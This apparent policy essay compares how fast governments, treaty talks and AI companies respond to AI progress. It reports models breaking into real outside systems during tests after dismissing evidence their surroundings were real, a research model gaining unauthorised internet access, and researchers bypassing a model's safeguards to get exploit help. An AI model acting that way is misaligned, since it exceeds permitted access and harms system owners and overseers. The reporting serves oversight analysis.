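The Commission announced the delay to the high-risk rules on November 19, 2025. The rules cover uses such as analyzing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Employers were using software to screen applicants well before 2021, so the full lag is longer than the table shows.

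The postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, about eight months after the Commission announced it and six days before the original deadline. Amending an act is much easier than writing one, so comparing those eight months with the 39 the original act took isn't fair. But they show that European procedure allows fast action when a deadline requires it.

Lawmakers delayed the requirements after passing the law, officially because the technical standards and guidelines companies needed weren't ready. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lawmakers wanted companies to have these before the requirements began. A bank, for example, can't easily show that its loan software meets a legal requirement if nobody has settled how to test for it.

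On the software measure, AI would improve by a factor of 5 to 16 during the EU's 16-month delay for stand-alone systems. That figure probably overstates the damage, because the duties fall on whoever builds or uses a system for hiring or lending, and most of them would apply equally well to a much better system. The delay mainly harms people who apply for jobs and loans, who go another 16 months without the added protection.

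The amendments that delayed the high-risk rules also added new prohibited practices and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way had a shorter delay and began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The EU also acted faster on general-purpose models than the date of the original proposal implies. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, and lawmakers then added rules for such models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, about 32 months after ChatGPT's release, though the AI Office's full enforcement powers were due only a year later.

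### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons since 2013. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. In 2021, the countries agreed only to keep talking (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021). On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start drafting a text.

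News outlets disagreed about whether that was progress. The Science Diplomat's headline was *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, and its article reports that experts have two years for the work. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, treats the same result as a failure, because most states had wanted a mandate for a binding treaty and instead got a mandate for an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Both descriptions are accurate, since countries moved from discussing rules to drafting them but left open whether the rules will be binding.

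If the experts finish on time, they will produce a text 15 years after the first talks. Any ratification or enforcement would come later. Putting even the 13 years so far into the formula with *d* = 7 gives growth of about five million times, which mostly shows that the formula shouldn't be stretched this far. METR's series begins in 2019, and how dangerous a drone is has little to do with how long a programming task it could finish.

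The delay also has as much to do with the forum as with AI. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. The Guardian reports that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, so its members would probably have been slow to regulate a much simpler technology too.

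### American orders and the withdrawal of two models

The United States acted much faster in 2026, mostly through executive power. On June 2, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that the section containing these provisions does not authorize mandatory licensing.

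Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had worked with the government on this approach for ten weeks, which means the work began in late April, about six weeks before the order. Six weeks is very short for a government, but the response could also be dated from October 2023, when President Biden signed a broad AI order that Trump rescinded in January 2025. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in the new order resemble those in the old one, so the government was partly rebuilding something it had removed 16 months earlier. Counting only new policies, and not the ones withdrawn, makes institutions look quicker than they are.

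Ten days after the June order, the government imposed export controls that did bind a developer. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in cyber defense. The Commerce Department's controls, imposed on June 12, barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

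Measured from the release, the response lag was three days. AI hardly changes in three days at any plausible doubling time, so the formula gives a gap of almost zero, though it does not measure whether the response made anyone safer.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models already on the market found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the controls removed two products but left the same ability freely available in others. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The government could also reply that even a harmless bypass is a warning, because a safeguard that fails once may fail again on something worse.

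In response to the episode, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. This is the best-documented effect of any response in the table, but it applies to only one technique, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted to make its product available again.

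Critics objected more to the absence of rules than to the government's speed. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary and after the fact, and suspected that the administration was using the controls to punish Anthropic, with which it had been in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It also pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before they act. Without one, nobody can predict how severely a government will respond to the next bypass.

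By late June, it was doubtful that the American approach was still voluntary. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, roughly on schedule, but declined to publish it. Developers may well comply after seeing what the government can do to a competitor, but outsiders can't tell what the framework requires or whether it has stopped anything dangerous.

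### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). These "morally binding" commitments have no legal force, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

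The Accord originally had no deadlines. The government's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, and on December 3 it met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
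| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Most of the commitments are specific enough for outsiders to check, such as hiring an auditor by New Year's Eve. But hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee a completed audit. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the standards they would presumably check against are due a month after they are hired. The last commitment is weaker still, because a company that aims to hold a meeting but doesn't has arguably kept its word.

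### Break-ins during tests, and OpenAI's pauses

Part of the December agreement matches a problem that became known only that summer. The companies promised a process for controls to keep models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

By mid-2026, several developers' models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into such systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what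 they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

These failures concern preparedness as much as capability. Developers run such tests to find out what a model can do before it can hurt anyone, but these tests caused harm themselves. The minimum standards under the Accord are due on January 31, about six months after the first disclosure on July 30. On the software measure, AI would improve by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in that time, which is modest if the standards address the problem.

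OpenAI responded to its own difficulties by pausing some of its work twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its training by trial and error, and Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules. From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules that followed in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

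A company that pauses loses time to its rivals, so two pauses in six weeks are a stronger sign of commitment than a published principle. The new rules also include details an outsider could test, such as the 35 seconds. But the September incident happened within weeks of the first pause, so whatever OpenAI changed in August didn't prevent it. No law stops OpenAI from dropping the rules if a competitor pulls ahead, and leading companies have backed away from such commitments before.

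### Whether responses are speeding up

Responses appear to have become much faster over these episodes. The EU took 39 months to pass a law. The American government took six weeks to issue an order and three days to pull two models, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training almost immediately.

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Within seven months, the government had also written an order, imposed and lifted controls, and obtained dated commitments from six companies. To do all that so quickly, officials must have known something about frontier models.

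But the comparison mixes different kinds of response. A letter from the Commerce Department takes less time than a law that 27 countries have to agree on, and that was also true in 2016. Showing acceleration would require comparing laws with laws and emergency orders with emergency orders.

Responses to recent AI also look fast because the slow ones aren't finished yet and so aren't counted. Suppose 60 new capabilities appear every January, and the responses to them each take a different number of months, from 1 to 60. After one year, institutions have finished 12 responses to that January's capabilities, with an average lag of 6.5 months. After five years they have finished all 60, with an average lag of 30.5 months. Anyone who compares the finished responses to this year's capabilities with those to capabilities from five years ago will conclude that institutions have become almost five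 times faster, even though their speed hasn't changed.

A fairer measure would be the share of each year's new capabilities that had a working response within 12 months. In the example, that share is 20% every year. None of the preparedness indices measures anything similar, and it would be hard to decide what counts as "working".

A skeptic could object that the quick responses are voluntary, reactive or untested. These objections aren't equally strong. That the responses are voluntary matters somewhat less than it seems, since the events of June showed that the American government can compel a company, though it may not want to. Reacting to events isn't a fault in itself, because every delayed response is a reaction, and how bad the delay is depends on how much harm happens in the meantime.

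The lack of testing is the more serious problem. If a safety team, an audit or an unpublished framework turns out to do nothing, then the lag did not end after three months or six weeks and is still growing. Someone independent would have to check whether these measures work, and the United Nations panel judges that the institutions for independently assessing AI's capabilities and risks "remain embryonic".

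On this evidence, the gap has widened for the EU's high-risk rules, where the lag grew by 16 to 24 months while AI progress sped up, though those rules should stay relevant as AI changes. For autonomous weapons, the lag is so long that a change in AI's doubling time makes little difference. For American oversight and company practice, the gap may have narrowed since the spring of 2026. That depends on whether the new controls work, and a company could meet every deadline in the Accord without anyone finding out whether they do.

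## How forecasts of AI progress affect preparation

An institution that needs three years to respond to a new AI capability will be ready on time only if it starts three years before the capability arrives. The capability does not exist yet at that point, so the institution has to use a forecast to decide when to start. If AI progresses faster than forecast, the institution will start too late.

### Preparing early or late

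Suppose a hospital group wants protection from AI agents that can break into networks on their own. Replacing its old computers takes three years and costs $30 million. If such agents are in wide use before the group is protected, it loses $20 million a year. For simplicity, assume the agents come into wide use in exactly three years or never.

If the group starts now, it pays $30 million whether or not the agents arrive. If it waits and they never arrive, it pays nothing. If it waits and they do arrive, it pays the same $30 million and also takes three years of losses, for a total cost of $90 million.

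| Chance that the agents arrive | Average cost of starting now | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 million | $9 million |
| 33% | $30 million | $30 million |
| 60% | $30 million | $54 million |
| 90% | $30 million | $81 million |

The two options cost the same when the chance is

*p* = *C* / (*C* + 3*H*)

where *C* is the cost of preparing and *H* is one year's loss. Here that is one in three. With losses of $190 million a year, it falls to 5%.

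A forecasting error therefore matters only if it puts the planner on the wrong side of that threshold. Overestimating the danger can waste at most $30 million. Underestimating it costs more as the possible losses grow, so even a fairly small chance of severe harm justifies starting early. Real cases are more complicated because new computers also help against human hackers, and the agents might arrive after one year rather than three.

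### The record of recent forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

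The table combines some of Todd's figures with results from two other sources. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gives Mathematical Olympiad forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom heard about it through an AI newsletter or social media.

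| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Same | Experts in the tournament | 8.6% chance | Same |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
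| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was the worst. The researchers answered in December 2024 and had in mind a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd dates the first AI solution to September 2026, and in November AI helped to prove another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The median expert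 was right that this would probably happen but expected it much too late.

Todd gives two reasons for the inaccurate benchmark forecasts. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that low scores tend to grow by multiples. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one year, a similar amount of progress later might take it from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

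### Problems with scoring the forecasts

Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October of that year, which made forecasts that were too slow easier to identify than those that were too fast. A forecast is wrong as soon as AI exceeds it, but one that expects too much progress can't be ruled wrong until the deadline. For example, Todd's forecast that frontier AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it couldn't yet be judged. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has the same problem. It scores ten predictions about what AI would probably not do that year. By August, one had clearly failed, because Claude Fable had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, but the predictions that still held couldn't be confirmed until December.

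Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within the range given. The other two, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were too low. Both benchmarks reward step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning models improved faster than expected, so the two misses are closer to one surprise than two.

Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was too low even without Epoch AI's corrections to the answer key, because AI had reached about 40% by the end of 2025, months before the corrections were made.

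The 421 people surveyed are an exception to "almost everyone". Their median forecast was nearly exact on FrontierMath and on a test of machine-learning research, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity. But they were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

How accurate company leaders' forecasts look depends heavily on which ones are counted. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. Todd calls that a small error, but at the upper end the wait was three times as long as forecast. With the same proportional error, a planner who relied on a three-year forecast would be six years early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. By August it had settled five well-known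 predictions and marked four as missed, all for being too fast, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss.

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, was too fast on most measures but too slow on AI company revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its writers, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

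The tournament evidence against superforecasters is somewhat weaker than it looks. Longterm Wiki reports that they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. But scoring only the events that happened favors anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of ten events, two of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but still averages only 20% on the events that happened. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy.

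Superforecasters also seem to have adjusted their forecasts. In spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years sooner than experts expected, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both groups were still cautious about the near term, expecting the longest tasks at that success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

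### Disagreement about the long run

The same survey also covered a much broader milestone, a commercially available AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In November, guests on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast gave much earlier dates for milestones that were in some ways more extreme. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher known for longer timelines. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gives the view of the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board.

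| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | Beats most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Median superforecaster | Same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | Same | Over 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |

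An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

The panel's dates may include time for its members to notice and agree that such AI exists, because the question was whether most of them would agree that it does. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its first panel report after critics objected that, on a similar question, it had treated predictions of the panel's later judgment as predictions of events. The panel also answered in April and May, before AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem.

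A median date doesn't show how likely the milestone is to come early, which planners may need to know. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the milestone would come before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Together, these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. A school system that needs ten years to retrain its teachers should give that 20% chance more weight than the median date of 2050.

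The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo matters less for planning than it might seem from their numbers. In the hospital example, starting early is worthwhile if the probability is above 33%, so waiting would be better under Erdil's 20% forecast and starting would be better under Kokotajlo's 50%. But if the losses were large enough to lower the threshold to 5%, starting would be better under both forecasts. The two agreed that the world needs a plan that makes sense either way. If Kokotajlo is right, though, a response that takes three years would arrive too late even if it began today, which is a reason to put faster measures first.

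### Wrong about benchmarks, right about the economy

People who expected slow progress on benchmarks also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and so far they have been right about the economy. Todd agreed with them on this and still does. A forecaster can be wrong about benchmarks but right about the economy because economic effects depend on adoption as well as capability, and organizations adopt AI slowly. In late 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks. Most forecasters had expected 4%, a much smaller underestimate than the one for FrontierMath.

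Epoch AI's survey supports the distinction between predicting benchmark scores and predicting when machines will reach human level. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later predicted benchmark scores about equally well. Some people with long timelines, including Erdil, expect scores to rise quickly but think they are weak evidence about real work. Revenue fits this pattern less well, because customers paid for AI much sooner than either group expected.

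Planners should use different forecasts for different problems. A labor ministry needs to know how fast employers will adopt AI, while a power company worried about cyberattacks needs to know when the first capable attacker could have the tools. Benchmark forecasts are more relevant to the power company's question, though they have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

### Experts, AI company staff and the public

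The American public is less optimistic about AI than experts are. Stanford HAI cites a survey in which 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. A Pew Research Center poll covered by KIRO 7 found a similar gap, with 56% of experts and 17% of the public expecting AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public did. Experts answered almost the same way in the Pew and Forecasting Research Institute surveys, but the public's answers differed by 25 points, so the size of the gap depends a lot on the sample or the wording.

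People who expect AI to do little good may still expect it to cause substantial change. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from AI.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked more directly about speed. In August 2026 they put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees. The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but not about 2030:

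| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| AI can do at least 80% of their own current work | 5% (those with jobs) | Over half |

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories of the labor market. Experience probably explains part of the difference, since Anthropic's staff use frontier models every day. But people who expect AI to have very large effects are also more likely to join Anthropic, and employees have a stake in the company's success.

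The public's 39% is less reliable than the sample size suggests. It comes from an online panel that people chose to join, and it leaves out those who answered "don't know". *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that 12% to 21% of respondents gave that answer, depending on the question. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. The public figure rose to 44% when the pollster repeated the survey in September, so expectations can change quickly.

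### Whether low expectations reduce preparation

Forecasts of AI progress plausibly affect preparation. In the hospital example, a manager who puts the chance at 5% will wait, and one who puts it at 60% will buy new computers. But these surveys measure what people expect and don't track what they do next.

Institutions' behavior gives only mixed support to the idea that expecting faster AI progress leads to more preparation. AI company staff have some of the highest expectations, yet their employers got poor grades for existential safety, and several backed away from commitments to pause. Competition can apparently outweigh the effect of a forecast. The European Union's official reason for delaying its high-risk rules was unfinished technical standards, not low expectations, though officials might have worked faster on the standards if their expectations had been higher.

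Preparation may depend more on the public's priorities than on its expectations. Although most Americans feared AI-related job losses in late 2025, only about 0.6% named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The 421 forecasters had expected 2%. A legislator who reads both polls could conclude that voters are worried about AI but won't vote against politicians who neglect it.

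To test directly how expectations affect preparation, researchers could brief a random half of a few hundred school districts or hospitals on recent forecasts and their errors, then check a year later which of the whole group had changed their budgets, training or security. If the briefed half expected faster progress but had prepared no more than the rest, better forecasts alone wouldn't do much to shorten the response lag.

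## Ways to narrow the gap

Some proposals slow the growth of AI's capabilities, and some delay general access to them. Others speed up society's response or limit the damage when that response comes too late.

| What changes | Main proposals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability | Slowing or pausing development | Hard to verify, and rivals may not slow down |
| Time before wide access | Staged access | Gives a few people control over powerful AI |
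| Speed of response | Rules triggered by tests, independent testing, monitoring, public expertise | Tests wear out, and experts are scarce |
| Harm when the response is late | Protection for likely victims, backups, compensation | Some harm is irreversible |

### The adaptation buffer

A new capability usually appears first in a few models that their developers control. The adaptation buffer is the time from then until the capability is cheap and widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argued that governments should use this time to build defenses, because they can't keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation forever.

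It is hard to control an AI ability permanently because models with that ability keep getting cheaper to build. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so a government can monitor those companies. But to stop terrorists from getting AI help with an attack on the power grid, it would have to control every model above a certain level of ability, and more people can build or run such models each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

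Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in one year and $6 in two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the AI model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

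The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, including one of 3.23-fold a year on the AIME mathematics exam and some of up to 1,000-fold.

| Yearly fall in price | Cost of a $1,000 task after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $310 | $96 |
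| 13-fold | $77 | $6 |
| 75-fold at first, slowing steadily to 4.7-fold | $27 | $3 |

The cost of a real attack may fall more slowly than this, because Roodman and Bye measured mathematics, science questions and games of skill, and a criminal also has to pay for failed attempts and for people to supervise the work.

A low price alone doesn't end the buffer, because a developer can sell a model cheaply and still block misuse. Developers lose that control with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of safeguards. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The lag seems somewhat longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate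 of four to seven months.

These figures may be a little low. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, as expected if developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. Capabilities also take time to reach ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best models a home graphics card can run were up to a year behind the frontier.

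A buffer of four to ten months is too short for a three-year legislative process. A hospital could use that time to install software fixes and practice working without its computers, but probably not to replace them.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying wide release and forecasting dangerous capabilities. If researchers can tell a year ahead that frontier models will help novices break into networks, and open models gain that ability six months after frontier models do, defenders get 18 months to prepare rather than six. They could train the operators of power and water systems or plan how to recover from an attack. For biological threats, Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

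Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if several threats arrive at once, and is much less hopeful that it would work against AI that escapes human control.

### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer first gives a new model to a small group, often people who defend computer systems, and widens access later. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, and the American order of June 2026 set up voluntary early access for the government. The best evidence for the approach is that security fixes to Firefox jumped once its makers had help from advanced models.

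The drawback of limiting early access is that somebody has to choose who gets the most powerful AI. A bank with early access can fix its systems before its competitors can, and a government could reward companies it likes with access. Open release avoids this problem and lets outsiders examine the models.

The dispute over open models is partly about how long restrictions should last. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but people can copy a model's files. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic didn't sign a 2026 open letter in support of open weights. But the company said it had never advocated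 a ban, and called instead for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", or training a model on the outputs of someone else's.

These objections are strong against permanent restrictions. They are weaker against a delay of a few months with published rules about who gets access.

### Limiting the harm from AI-assisted fraud

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some dangerous capabilities will spread despite efforts to prevent it. It notes that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

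The path to harm can be divided into five steps: a developer builds a capability, people get access to it, someone uses it harmfully, a first harm occurs, and further damage follows. Society can adapt at each of the last three steps by avoiding the harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage.

The framework's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails tailored to a company's staff. The framework also fits invoice fraud, in which emails that appear to come from suppliers ask for payment to a new bank account.

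| Way of adapting | Measures against fake invoices | What they reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Companies hide staff contact details, and police prosecute fraudsters | Number of attempts |
| Defend | Staff learn to spot fakes, and a second employee approves any new account | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Remedy | Banks freeze and return stolen money | Loss per successful attempt |

Total losses are the product of the three quantities in the last column. Suppose criminals send 10,000 emails, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $50,000, for total losses of $500,000. If AI lets the criminals send ten times as many emails, losses rise to $5 million. Halving all three quantities then reduces losses to $625,000, so three modest improvements nearly cancel a tenfold increase in attacks without anyone having to control the AI model.

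Adaptation also preserves useful uses of AI. A developer that blocks questions about viruses makes a bioterrorist's work harder, but also a medical student's.

The framework organizes ideas but doesn't show which measures work. Bernardi and colleagues say they aren't judging the merits of their examples, though they do cite historical cases of successful adaptation, such as the fall in pedestrian deaths in Britain, which speed limits and safety campaigns helped bring about. Fraud is also an unusually favorable case because a bank can sometimes return the money, while nothing can be done for a patient who died during a cyberattack. The burden of adapting also falls on potential victims, including small firms with only one person to approve invoices.

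### Rules triggered by measured capabilities

A legislature can write a rule now that takes effect only when a model reaches a certain level of capability. The developer tests its model at set points, and if a result is above the threshold, the developer must act, for example by strengthening safeguards or halting training. Lawmakers then don't have to guess when the danger will arrive, which eases the evidence dilemma somewhat.

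*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts from around the time of GPT-4, in which 98% wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities and 93% wanted them to pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. The survey does not show whether these measures would work.

Such a rule is only as good as its test, and tests saturate, meaning that models all reach the top score and the test can no longer rank them. This is a problem when the test measures a dangerous ability only indirectly. If every frontier model gets full marks on a biology exam, the results don't show whether any of them could help make a weapon. Saturation doesn't matter for a test of whether a model can take over a simulated company network, because full marks show that it can.

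A regulator needs a steady supply of new questions. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI. They recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing how experts write and score them. Outsiders could then check the method without contaminating the test.

Another version limits risk itself. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a law that allows each company less than a 1% risk per month of causing an existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors. This limit is not strict, since a steady 1% a month compounds to about 11% a year. Nobody can measure such a risk to the nearest percentage point, and Lifland and colleagues admit that a subjective standard is vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

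### Independent testing, monitoring and public expertise

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders from organizations such as METR who have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this on its own and has since begun working with such evaluators.

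The proposal borrows from bank supervision, where officials work inside the banks they oversee. That precedent is only mildly encouraging, because large American banks had resident examiners before the financial crisis of 2007–08. If access is voluntary, an evaluator who is too critical may also lose it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei now wants a law requiring tests by government or licensed testers, who could block both a model's release and its further training. Such a law would fix the access problem, but the testers would still need to be competent.

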